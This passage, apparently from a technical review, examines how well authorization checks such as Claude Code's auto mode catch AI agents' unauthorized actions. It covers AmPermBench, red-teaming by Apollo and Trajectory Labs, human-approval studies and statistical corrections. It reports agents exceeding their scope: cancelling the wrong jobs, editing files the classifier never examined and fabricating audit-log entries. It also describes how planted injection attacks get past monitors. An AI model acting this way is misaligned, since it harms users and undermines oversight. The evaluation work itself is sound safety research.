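The counts are consistent, but one published rate is wrong. Ji and colleagues report a false positive rate of 29.5% for restarting services, which is 13 blocks out of all 44 actions instead of the 40 benign ones.

Of the 253 actions, 142 were dangerous, a base rate of 56%. Every task has the same number of prompts, but the assistant attempted far more dangerous actions in some tasks than in others. The task of deleting stored files accounts for 59% of the dangerous actions. Without it, the miss rate would be 64%, or 37 of the remaining 58 dangerous actions.

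The 95% confidence interval for the overall miss rate is 73.8% to 87.4%. Ji and colleagues calculated it by resampling whole prompts, because actions from the same prompt tend to resemble each other. The interval accounts for chance variation among prompts but not for the choice of tasks, so a different set of four operations tasks could easily have given a rate outside it.

### Where the 115 misses came from

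Of the 115 missed actions, 51 were file edits that the classifier never examined, because auto mode exempts edits inside the project folder. The classifier examined the other 91 dangerous actions and missed 64 of them, or 70.3%. If *u* is the share of dangerous actions that bypass the classifier, and *m*꜀ is its miss rate on the rest, the miss rate of the whole system is:

*m* = *u* + (1 − *u*)*m*꜀ = 0.359 + 0.641 × 0.703 ≈ 0.81

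Of the 51 edits, 49 came from the task of deleting stored files. The test environment kept its list of stored files in the project folder, and when the assistant could not find the command-line tool it expected, it often edited the list instead. Ji and colleagues checked auto mode's debug log and found no classifier calls for these edits. They don't consider this deliberate evasion, since the assistant was using whatever tool was available.

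A test that feeds commands straight to the classifier cannot find this gap, because the edits never reach the classifier. One such edit is enough to show that the gap exists, whatever the mix of cases. Its importance in practice depends on how often project files control live systems. Ji and colleagues give configuration management, infrastructure defined in code and data pipelines as examples. Their 36% figure can't be used to estimate that frequency, because it partly reflects how often the assistant failed to find a tool in the container.

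*Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tested a recent version of Claude Code, notes that file operations already allowed inside the working folder still skip the classifier.

The edits account for less than half of the difference between 17% and 81%. If the classifier had missed only 17% of the 91 actions it examined, the overall miss rate would have been about 47%. The rest comes from the classifier's verdicts on those actions.

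Those verdicts barely separated dangerous actions from benign ones. The classifier blocked 27 of the 91 dangerous actions it examined (29.7%) and 22 of the 69 benign ones (31.9%). Of its blocks, 55% were right, about the same as blocking at random, because 57% of the examined actions were dangerous.

One likely reason is that the classifier doesn't receive tool results, including the list that shows which job is Sam's. Ji and colleagues suspect that it relies instead on how drastic a command looks. The classifier missed 94.4% of dangerous actions when the prompt named a single target and 77.6% when the prompt covered the widest range. They treat this comparison as exploratory because the mix of tasks also changes between the levels. The two confidence intervals, 83.3–100% and 65.6–88.9%, overlap, although Ji and colleagues write that they do not.

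Auto mode made little difference to how the tasks turned out. The assistant completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode, compared with 38 when nothing checked its actions. With one run per prompt, a difference of four tasks could easily be chance.

### Why the 17% and 81% figures don't conflict

According to Ji and colleagues, Anthropic's 17% covers oversteps that occurred during ordinary work, while every AmPermBench task puts authorized and unauthorized targets side by side. The assistant therefore has many more chances to choose wrongly in AmPermBench, and the classifier has less information to judge by.

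The difference in workload is easier to see in the false positive rates. Auto mode blocked 31.9% of the benign commands it examined in AmPermBench, while Anthropic measured a rate of only 0.4% on logged calls. Benign actions in AmPermBench include restarting production services, which looks risky even when the user has asked for it. The benchmark's false positive rate was 9.2% on low-risk prompts and 34.8% on high-risk ones.

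The prompts are also unlike most real requests, as many instruct the assistant to "act directly instead of asking a follow-up" if it has enough information. This instruction discourages the assistant from checking with the user, and the classifier may treat it as broader permission than the rule allows. Vague wording seems to matter less than the emphasis on ambiguity suggests. The miss rate was 80.8% for the most explicit prompts and 87.8% for the vaguest, with no steady trend between them.

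The 81% miss rate applies to everyday use only to the extent that dangerous actions there resemble those in AmPermBench. If a fraction *w* of them do, and auto mode misses 81% of those and 17% of the rest, its overall miss rate would be (17 + 64*w*)%, which is about 20% when *w* is 0.05 and 49% when *w* is 0.5. Neither *w* nor a base rate for everyday use can be estimated from AmPermBench, because its designers chose which situations to include.

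Later papers may repeat the figure without this qualification. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites the 17% and then adds that external testing found a rate "as high as 81%", without mentioning there that the workload was different. A reader could take the second number as a correction of the first.

### Doubtful labels

The rule for what the user authorized is mechanical, but the judge model still had to determine what each action affected. A person who independently labelled 50 of the actions agreed with the judge on 44. Ji and colleagues report that reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. But those six come from a sample, and at the same rate of disagreement, about 30 of the full 253 labels would be disputed. If all 30 were benign actions that the judge had counted as misses, the miss rate would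 be 85 out of 112, or 76%.

Some published transcripts suggest errors in the other direction. In one session, the user asked about a job on the production system, but the assistant cancelled a development job by editing the job list. The judge identified no target for the edit and labelled it benign. It then labelled the next command dangerous, although that command only logged the cancellation. In another session, the judge labelled an edit to Sam's job benign in the same way.

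The job task has 40 edits labelled benign. Even if all of them were dangerous, auto mode would have missed 155 of 182 dangerous actions (85%), so the overall finding that most dangerous actions got through would still hold.

The 70.3% for the classifier alone is less reliable. Some of its misses were log entries, which a check might reasonably allow. According to Ji and colleagues, the few attempts it caught in the stored-files task were also log entries, fabricated in audit logs. Counting only changes to the jobs and files themselves might give quite a different rate.

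### Dependence on the assistant

AmPermBench used one assistant, and auto mode can be scored only on the calls that assistant tries to make. *Ajar* (2026) had the same limitation when it compared auto mode with other defences. Anthropic does not offer auto mode separately, so the researchers had to get Claude Code's assistant to propose each test call. It sometimes didn't, so auto mode was scored on fewer calls than the other defences. When the researchers put the instruction to make the call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, presumably because a request from the user counts as permission. The way testers elicit a call can therefore affect whether it is dangerous.

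Another assistant could have given the classifier a very different set of actions. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran five combinations of assistant software and model on 2,208 operations prompts, without any check on the actions. The share of runs in which the assistant changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary ranged from 27.0% for Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 46.3% for OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4. The first combination stopped to ask the user a question in 44.5% of runs, and the second did so in 1.7%.

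The assistant also exceeded the necessary scope more often when the request was vague. In runs where it acted, it did so 31.4% of the time when the prompt identified the target exactly and 87.0% of the time when the prompt described the target most vaguely. The average depends heavily on the choice to put half of the prompts in the two vaguer levels. Ji, Zhang and colleagues describe their rates as a stress test, not a prediction of how often incidents occur.

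Their scoring avoids the problem with log entries. For each task, they wrote down in advance what the assistant should change and what it should leave alone, then compared the environment before and after the run. A cancelled job counts the same whether the assistant cancelled it with a command or by editing a file. To score an authorization check with this method, a tester would also need to link each change to the call that caused it.

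### Tests that Anthropic commissioned

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot to develop methods for testing monitors of coding assistants. According to Anthropic, Apollo spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic attacks that had got past auto mode, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the user's environment. Apollo then tested the new version on further attacks that Anthropic had no access to.

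Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The new version of auto mode caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss about 8%, so the improvement does not seem confined to the attacks Anthropic had studied. Anthropic does not report the number of attacks or whether the new version also blocks more benign calls.

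Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures and they are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The real rate may not be lower, though, since an earlier version missed 17% of real overeager actions, which may be harder to recognise than openly malicious ones. Apollo's result is better evidence that the new version outperforms the old one on such attacks than of how often either version errs in real use.

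For the other commissioned test, Trajectory Labs built 72 scenarios with planted instructions, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

Ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent cases, since an assistant that resists it once will probably resist it again. A cautious reader would therefore count 72 cases instead of 720. If a share *p* of all such scenarios would succeed, the chance of seeing no success in 72 is (1 − *p*)⁷². That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 4.1%, so the result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4%. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper limit would be 0.4%. The true limit is between the two and applies only to scenarios like the ones tested.

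The zero is also weak evidence about the classifier, because auto mode had almost nothing to stop. With permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, or about 2 in 2,160 if that average covers the same three models. The attacks had also been prepared against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and might have worked better if Trajectory Labs had adapted them to the newer ones.

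A check's effect is easier to see in the results for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. However, these results cannot be used to rank the two products' checks, because the underlying models differed so much in how well they resisted the attacks. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection for both products, which left out the safeguards in the companies' own versions. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

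The day after Anthropic published the results, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted "more independent confirmation". Later that month, he discussed an independent researcher's report of a successful attack on Claude Code in auto mode. One success shows that the true rate of successful attacks is above zero, but it isn't enough to estimate that rate.

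## Experiments and surveys on what people authorize

In most tests of authorization checks, the reference labels come from a researcher, a fixed rule or another model. But permission comes from the user, so several research groups have shown people an assistant's requests and recorded their decisions. These decisions are hard to use as reference labels, because the action a person approves may differ from the one they prefer, and they may not have authorized either.

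Suppose someone asks an assistant to arrange a trip, and the assistant asks to read their recent bank transactions to help with the budget. This call goes beyond what the person authorized, because the request for a trip did not include it. The person may also have stated a preference earlier that an assistant should never read their bank records. When the permission prompt appears, they may still click "allow", which is an approval. A check that blocks the call before the prompt appears is right about the authorization and the preference, but a tester who labels calls by people's clicks would count the block as a false positive.

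### One planted command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

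The testers blocked 143 of the planted commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a tester had reviewed the commands that auto mode allowed, the total would have risen only from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5% of those it missed, so the testers and auto mode tended to overlook the same commands.

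Chance cannot explain a gap this size, but the 89% is less precise than a rate from 1,053 independent trials would be. Anthropic does not say how many different commands the vendor planted. If there were nine, each used equally often, a classifier that always missed one and caught the other eight would also score 89%.

The testers' performance fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed flat. The overall 13.6% therefore depends on when the vendor planted the commands, and Anthropic does not say whether the timing was random. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but testers who click through quickly may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

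The results don't include a false positive rate for the testers or for auto mode. In actual use, people reject about 3% of prompts. If the testers rejected ordinary prompts at the same rate, they were four or five times as likely to reject a planted command, so some of them were reading the prompts. After 50 prompts, they rejected 5% of planted commands, barely more than the 3% of prompts people reject in actual use.

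The unfamiliar codebase could have affected the comparison. The testers had no work of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. They also didn't know the project as its developers would, such as which branch belongs to a colleague. That knowledge would help most with overeager actions and honest mistakes. The planted commands were obviously dangerous, and they may have had no connection to the task because the vendor swapped them in. Auto mode missed 11% of them, compared with 17% of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's earlier test.

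Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It commissioned the study and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default, but it did not list the commands. A company's classifier is likely to do well on commands that fit the company's own idea of danger. The experiment is good evidence that people who click through many prompts miss plainly dangerous commands, and that auto mode catches most of those commands. It is much weaker evidence about how auto mode compares with developers judging doubtful actions in their own projects.

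### Seven oversteps in a simulated day

Yan, who also tested a classifier of MCP tools, studied 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The session took about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were needed for the day's stated goals and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the bank transactions in the earlier example.

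One group of participants approved or denied every action. For a second group, Claude Sonnet 5 had decided beforehand which actions could run and which needed the participant's approval. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

People who decided case by case blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 39.6% for those with standing rules. The adjusted difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The group helped by the model blocked 53.9%, but its difference from the standing-rules group was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. After the initial random assignment, Yan recruited extra participants only for the standing-rules group. This does not seem to explain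 the result, since the gap was 25 points in the original sample.

The standing rules settled few decisions in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when the prompt appeared.

| Overreach action | Approved, case by case | Approved, model-selected prompts | Approved, standing rule of "ask" |
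|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column covers only people whose own rule was "ask". Those most opposed to an action may have chosen "never" and therefore not seen the prompt, so the higher approval rate does not prove that writing rules makes people more lenient.

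Yan counts the call to the airport as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but nearly everyone who saw the prompt approved it. Excluding that one action would raise the case-by-case group's blocking rate from 60% to 68%. Participants who approved the call did not necessarily overlook anything, since they may have wanted it, whereas Anthropic's testers probably had no reason to want a clearly dangerous command.

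Participants also approved some actions that they had earlier said an assistant should never take. Before the simulated day, they answered questions about what an assistant should do in several situations. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to an overreach action but later had an "ask" rule that covered it. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

The group with the model shows why a tester needs to follow a referred call to its outcome. Claude Sonnet 5 referred all seven overreach actions to the user, along with three of the required ones. A test that counted every referral as a catch would record no misses, but participants approved 46% of the overreach the model referred, allowing it to go ahead.

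Overreach made up 39% of the actions, far more than is likely in everyday use. On average, a person deciding case by case denied about 4.2 overreach actions and 0.65 required ones, so 87% of denials were right. If only 1 action in 1,000 were overreach and the same person denied the same share of each type, about 1% of denials would be right. Those shares would probably change too, because someone who sees an overstep in two prompts out of five has a reason to keep reading, and 18 prompts is well short of the 50 after which Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing.

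### Predicting what people choose

Surveys can collect many more decisions than a simulated working day. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked 307 smartphone users whether popular Android apps should have access to resources such as their location, contacts or camera. The 14,682 answers cover 111 tasks. Of these, 84 gave only the name of the app and the resource, while 27 described a situation. The researchers defined a correct answer for 12 of the 27. Six of those requests were essential to something the user was trying to do, such as camera access for taking a picture, and six were clearly unnecessary. The other 15 had no correct answer because they depended on personal preference.

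Six language models given no information about individual participants matched the majority's choice on 75% to 86% of the tasks. GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3, two of the six, matched individual answers only 66% and 67% of the time. Part of that gap is unavoidable because participants disagreed with each other, with more than 75% giving the same answer on only 4 of the 15 open tasks. If 60% of people would allow a request, a model that gives everyone the same answer can match at most 60% of them.

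Each participant had also written a short statement of their privacy preferences. Giving a model this statement raised average agreement to about 70%. With GPT-4o, agreement for individual users ranged from 22% to 100%. Groschupp and colleagues looked at the participants whose statements had hurt the predictions most and found that some had made choices that contradicted what they wrote.

The same decisions by the personalized GPT-4o also scored very differently depending on whose verdict counted as correct.

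| Standard for a correct decision | Essential requests | Unnecessary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's first answer | 91% | 55% |
| First answer, adjusted for later feedback | 95% | 79% |
| Researchers' expected answer | 99% | 87% |

For the middle row, Groschupp and colleagues showed participants some of the model's decisions with its reasons. Where participants had disagreed with the model about whether to allow a request, they now sided with it 49% of the time and against it 42% of the time. The researchers then applied these results to all the disagreements. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model was right or merely persuasive. A tester who shows labellers a check's reasoning before they give a verdict would face the same problem.

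The survey answers only partly matched what people did on their own phones. Some participants reported which permissions their apps had, and in the survey they allowed only 77% of the permissions they had granted in real life.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied assistants more directly in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They analysed answers from 203 people who imagined they were training a future personal assistant. Each answered 20 permission questions about tasks such as booking travel or filing taxes, and in 5 of the 20, the assistant requested some data that the task did not need. The study prepared participants to be careful more than ordinary prompts usually do. They first answered questions about privacy, which the researchers included to make them more cautious, and every permission question carried a warning that the assistant might collect the wrong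 data.

Even so, people often agreed to share more than necessary. Participants chose to share data 38% of the time even when they had judged it unnecessary and the researchers' list also classified it that way. Approval in this survey is therefore poor evidence that a task required the data.

Wu and colleagues then built a system that predicts a person's choices from their earlier decisions and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% on the quarter of requests where it was most confident. It would have shared 15% of the data that people wanted to withhold. Without the person's past decisions, its accuracy fell to 66.9%. People chose to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 scored decisions, so a program that always shared would have been right 69.3% of the time.

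These accuracies also leave out people's less settled answers. Participants could choose to share or withhold data always or only this time, but the researchers scored only the "always" and "never" answers, which on average made up less than half of the responses. A person who shares data once but wants the assistant to ask again may be harder to predict, and a check might also need to refer that kind of request to the user.

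Predictions are worse when people have more options. In *PRIVACYSIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) tested how well nine models predicted the answers of 1,000 people from five earlier studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues. The models received information about each person's background, experience with AI and attitudes to privacy, but none of their past decisions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 40.4% of answers. Most questions had four or five possible answers, so this is better than guessing but not comparable with accuracy on questions with two. Stated attitudes were often not the best predictor, because people did not always act on them.

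Predicting people's choices more accurately would not solve the labelling problem. A model that perfectly predicted the choices of Yan's case-by-case group would allow 40% of the overreach, and a tester who used those choices as labels would find no errors.

### When labellers disagree

A tester can instead ask outsiders whether a request authorized an action, but they may not agree. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 201 office tasks, each with a list of the changes the user has authorized. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint. Four of the eleven models tested also commented on an internal ticket about the same problem. The benchmark counts the comment as unauthorized, though a colleague might consider it helpful.

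To check the benchmark's labels, the researchers asked three people who had not worked on it whether the user had authorized each of 106 proposed changes (which the benchmark calls writes). They could answer yes, no or unsure. A majority answered yes or no for 78 changes and agreed with the benchmark's label on 72 of those (92.3%). In the other six, the benchmark forbade a change that most of the labellers accepted. The remaining 28 changes had no majority for yes or no, so a majority confirmed the label for only 68% of all 106 changes.

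How a tester handles contested cases can change a check's measured error rates severalfold. Suppose that 39 of the 78 clear cases are dangerous and the other 39 are benign, and that a check misses 3 of the dangerous cases and blocks 1 of the benign ones. Of the 28 contested cases, it allows 20 and blocks 8.

| Treatment of the 28 contested cases | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
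| Drop them | 3/39 = 7.7% | 1/39 = 2.6% |
| Label them all dangerous | 23/67 = 34.3% | 1/39 = 2.6% |
| Label them all benign | 3/39 = 7.7% | 9/67 = 13.4% |
| Count each as half dangerous, half benign | 13/53 = 24.5% | 5/53 = 9.4% |

Dropping the contested cases gives the lowest error rates, but those rates apply only to calls on which people agree. Forcing a verdict keeps every case in the test, and the choice of verdict determines which error rate rises. A tester would usually settle the cases one by one, as Zhang and colleagues did through discussion for OverAct. Readers then can't tell from the check's score that any of the labels were in doubt.

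The last row is a simple version of scoring by the share of people who agree. If a share *d* of the labellers consider a call dangerous, it counts as *d* of a dangerous call and 1 − *d* of a benign one. Then

false negative rate = sum of *d* over allowed calls / sum of *d* over all calls

false positive rate = sum of (1 − *d*) over blocked calls / sum of (1 − *d*) over all calls

This method keeps the disagreement visible, but no check can get a perfect score. Either verdict on an evenly split call adds half an error, so the 28 contested cases add 14 errors and limit accuracy to 92 out of 106, or 87%. The tester also has to decide how to treat "unsure", which accounted for 75 of the 318 answers in the audit. The tester could count it as half a vote each way or leave it out, which would give the remaining labellers more weight.

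None of these treatments credits a check for referring a contested call to the user, which may be the best response when the request is unclear. People can also disagree about whether the assistant should ask first. In a separate judgment, the labellers reached a majority on 13 tasks that the benchmark treats as ambiguous, and the majority favoured asking on 10 of them.

Changing the benchmark's rule has a similar effect to changing the labellers. For the same model actions, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorized change under the standard rule. The figure is 13.3% if permission to change one item also covers other changes to that item, and 7.6% if only changes visible outside the workspace count. The models' ranking was more stable than the rates, with a correlation of 0.83 between the rankings under the strictest and most lenient of these rules.

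The audit's tasks were designed to tempt assistants into overstepping, so it cannot show how often contested calls occur in everyday use. Most everyday calls are probably uncontroversial, but even a few contested ones could outnumber the dangerous ones. Suppose a log of 100,000 calls contains 100 clearly dangerous calls and 100 contested ones, and a check allows 17 of the dangerous calls and 70 of the contested ones. Its false negative rate is 17% if the tester drops the contested calls and 43.5% if the tester labels them dangerous.

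## Correcting results from an existing test set

A test set with the wrong proportions of each kind of call can still give a usable estimate if the tester knows how often each kind occurs in use. Correcting the results takes much less work than building a new test set, but every correction assumes that something stays the same between the test and everyday work.

### Weighting by stratum

The tester first sorts the calls into strata, which are groups such as all file edits, and gives each call a weight:

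weight = stratum's share of calls in use / stratum's share of calls in the test

The invented test below has 100 benign calls in each of three strata. External actions are calls that affect something beyond the user's machine, such as one that sends an email.

| Stratum | Benign calls tested | Wrongly blocked | Share of use | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 100 | 0 | 60% | 1.80 |
| Edits | 100 | 1 | 35% | 1.05 |
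| External actions | 100 | 12 | 5% | 0.15 |

The check wrongly blocked 13 of the 300 calls (12 external actions and one edit), an unweighted false positive rate of 4.3%. After weighting, the external actions count as 1.8 calls and the edit as 1.05, so the rate falls to 2.85/300, or 0.95%. If the check also misses 17% of dangerous calls and 1 call in 1,000 is dangerous, weighting raises its estimated precision from just under 2% to about 8%.

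Unequal weights usually cost precision in the statistical sense, because a few heavily weighted calls dominate the result. Survey statisticians measure the loss with Kish's effective sample size, which *weightflow* (2026), a paper on survey-weighting software, gives in this form:

*n*ₑff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Here it is 300²/436.5, or about 206, so the weighted test is roughly as informative as 206 calls drawn at random from use.

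That figure is only a guide. *balance* (2023), a paper on a similar package, points out that Kish's formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. In the example, nearly all the errors fall in the stratum with the smallest weight, so the estimate is less noisy than the formula implies. The bigger uncertainty is in the reads. A check that blocks none of 100 reads could still have a true error rate of up to 3% on reads, which would add 1.8 percentage points to the overall 0.95%. The tester would need about 1,800 reads without a wrongful block to bring that possible addition below 0.1 points.

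Weighting the false negative rate is harder because it requires each stratum's share of the *dangerous* actions, and usage statistics give shares of all calls. Those shares are close enough for the false positive rate, since nearly all calls are benign. But external actions could be only 5% of all calls and still be most of the dangerous ones. A tester who can't estimate the shares of dangerous actions can still report the lowest and highest false negative rates among the strata, because the overall rate must lie between them.

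### What weights cannot repair

If a kind of call occurs in use but not in the test, its weight is undefined because calculating it would require dividing by zero. Suppose that a tenth of benign calls in use are shell commands and the example test has none. The three tested strata then contribute 0.9 × 0.95%, or about 0.86%, to the false positive rate, and the shell commands could add between 0 and 10 percentage points. A tester who rescales the other weights to fill the gap assumes that the check errs on shell commands as often as on the other calls, but the test provides no evidence for that.

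Strata can also be too coarse. Suppose the test has 100 benign external actions, half of them to recipients the user has never contacted, and the check wrongly blocks 11 of the 50 to new recipients but only 1 of the 50 to known contacts. If new recipients make up a tenth of benign external actions in real use, the stratum's rate of wrong blocks is 0.1 × 22% + 0.9 × 2%, or 4%, instead of 12%. The overall rate falls from 0.95% to 0.55%. Matching on the tool's name would miss this difference, because the same email tool handles both kinds of message.

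Stratifying by tool name is almost useless for a shell. A tester could instead group commands by whether they change anything, whether the target is outside the project, and whether the user named the target. Each extra division leaves fewer test cases per stratum, so a division is worth making only if the check's error rate is likely to differ between the resulting groups.

### Adjusting for a different base rate

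When the base rate in use is known, the tester can put it into the earlier precision formula. If a developer has published only the precision on a test set, the tester can work with odds, meaning the number of right blocks for each wrong one:

odds in use = odds in the test × (dangerous calls per benign call in use) / (dangerous calls per benign call in the test)

The balanced test set discussed earlier had 415 right blocks and 2 wrong ones, so the odds that a block was right were 207.5 to 1. With 1 dangerous call for every 999 benign ones, the odds drop to about 0.21 to 1, equivalent to the same 17% precision as before.

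Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker apply this adjustment to single cases in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. If a classifier trained on balanced data gives a call a 90% probability of being dangerous, but only 1 call in 1,000 is dangerous in real use, the corrected probability is under 1%.

Usually nobody knows the base rate, but a tester can try to infer it from how often the check blocks calls in use. If *m* is the false negative rate, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the unknown base rate, then

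share of calls blocked = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

The tester takes *m* and *f* from the test set, reads the share of blocked calls from the log, and solves for *p*. No one has to label the log. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves that a general version of this method converges on the right answer as the samples grow, even with an inaccurate classifier, if three conditions hold. Each class must look the same in use as in the test, every class in use must appear in the test, and the classifier's verdicts must distinguish the classes.

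The last condition did not hold in AmPermBench, where auto mode's classifier blocked dangerous and benign commands at nearly the same rate. About 30% of commands would therefore be blocked whatever the base rate, and solving the equation would give a meaningless number.

The first condition is the most likely to fail. If users start running more scripts and the false positive rate rises from 0.4% to 0.95%, the check will block more calls even though no more calls are dangerous. A tester who still assumed a false positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17% would infer about 7 extra dangerous calls per 1,000.

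Saerens and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its verdicts. It takes the base rate in the training data as its first estimate and adjusts each new case's probability to match. The average of the adjusted probabilities becomes the new estimate, and the two steps repeat until the estimate settles. This method also assumes that each class looks the same in the new data as in the training data, and it needs reasonably accurate probabilities. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) therefore recalibrates them on labelled data first. The method can't be used on a check that returns only "allow" or "block", because there are no probabilities to adjust.

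Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data, using a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, the estimate was 18.1% with the method based on verdicts and 14.7% with the one based on probabilities. They had measured the network's error rates on its own training data, which may explain part of the overestimate. Estimates that are off by 5 to 8 percentage points would be useless for a base rate of 1 in 1,000, although the data were much harder to classify than most tool calls.

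### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A tester with a large log may have a language model label the calls, separately from the check being tested. The judge's own errors then distort the result, and the equation for blocked calls can correct for them. In epidemiology this is the Rogan–Gladen correction, after the two researchers who showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how many people have a disease. It uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of dangerous calls it flags) and specificity (the share of benign calls it clears):

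true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 2.5% of calls, the estimated true share of dangerous calls is 0.005/0.88, or about 0.6%. Out of 100,000 calls, the judge would flag about 510 dangerous ones and 1,990 benign ones. If its specificity were 97.5%, false flags alone would account for all 2,500, and the estimate would be zero. If its specificity were 98.5%, the estimate would be 1.1%. Below 97.5%, the formula returns a negative number, which Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing* treats as a sign that the assumed error rates don't fit the data.

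The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how well the tester knows the judge's specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If people had labelled 500 dangerous and 500 benign calls to measure the judge's error rates, the 0.6% estimate would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The paper also derives the best way to split a fixed number of human labels between dangerous and benign calls. An equal split is a poor choice when the judge's false flags outnumber its correct ones. In this example, the best split is roughly 17 benign calls for every dangerous one, which would reduce the margin to about 1 point.

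A similar effect appeared when *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments made the same criticism. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The correction mattered most where the raw share of similar pairs was low, at 5% to 8%, and changed a raw share of about 20% by less than a percentage point. With those error rates, the formula lowers a raw share of 5% to about 2%. Dangerous calls are probably much rarer than 5%, so the correction would matter even more for them.

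A judge's error rates can differ between the models it judges, so rates measured once may not be safe to reuse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this for judges that grade other models' answers. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator in the formula above. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any mistake in the numerator by about eleven. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, a corrected comparison could favour the wrong one with high confidence. Authorization checks could have the same problem if a judge recognises one assistant's oversteps more easily than another's.

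The correction can also fail for a single check if the judge tends to miss the same dangerous calls as the check. Suppose the check blocks 83 of 100 dangerous calls and misses 17, and the judge flags 95% of the blocked calls and 65% of the missed ones. The judge then finds about 79 blocked calls and 11 missed ones, so its overall sensitivity is about 90%, and the check appears to miss 12% of dangerous calls instead of 17%. Dividing both counts by 0.9 leaves the 12% unchanged, so the tester has to measure the judge's sensitivity separately for calls the check allowed and calls it blocked.

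### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference takes a different approach. A model labels every call in a large log, people label a small random sample of the same log, and the tester uses the sample to measure how far the model's labels are off on average:

estimate = share flagged in the log − (share flagged in the sample − share dangerous in the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 2.5% of 100,000 calls. In a sample of 2,000 of these calls, the judge flags 54 (2.7%), while people who review the same sample find 14 (0.7%) dangerous. The judge overstates the share of dangerous calls in the sample by 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all 100,000 calls is 0.5%. This method doesn't require estimating the judge's sensitivity or specificity, and the result is unbiased however poor the judge is.

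A poor judge makes the estimate noisier. *PPI++* (2023) refines the original method by multiplying the contribution of the judge's labels by a factor computed from the data. If those labels are uninformative, the factor is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. The paper reports that this is essentially never worse than using either the human labels alone or the original method.

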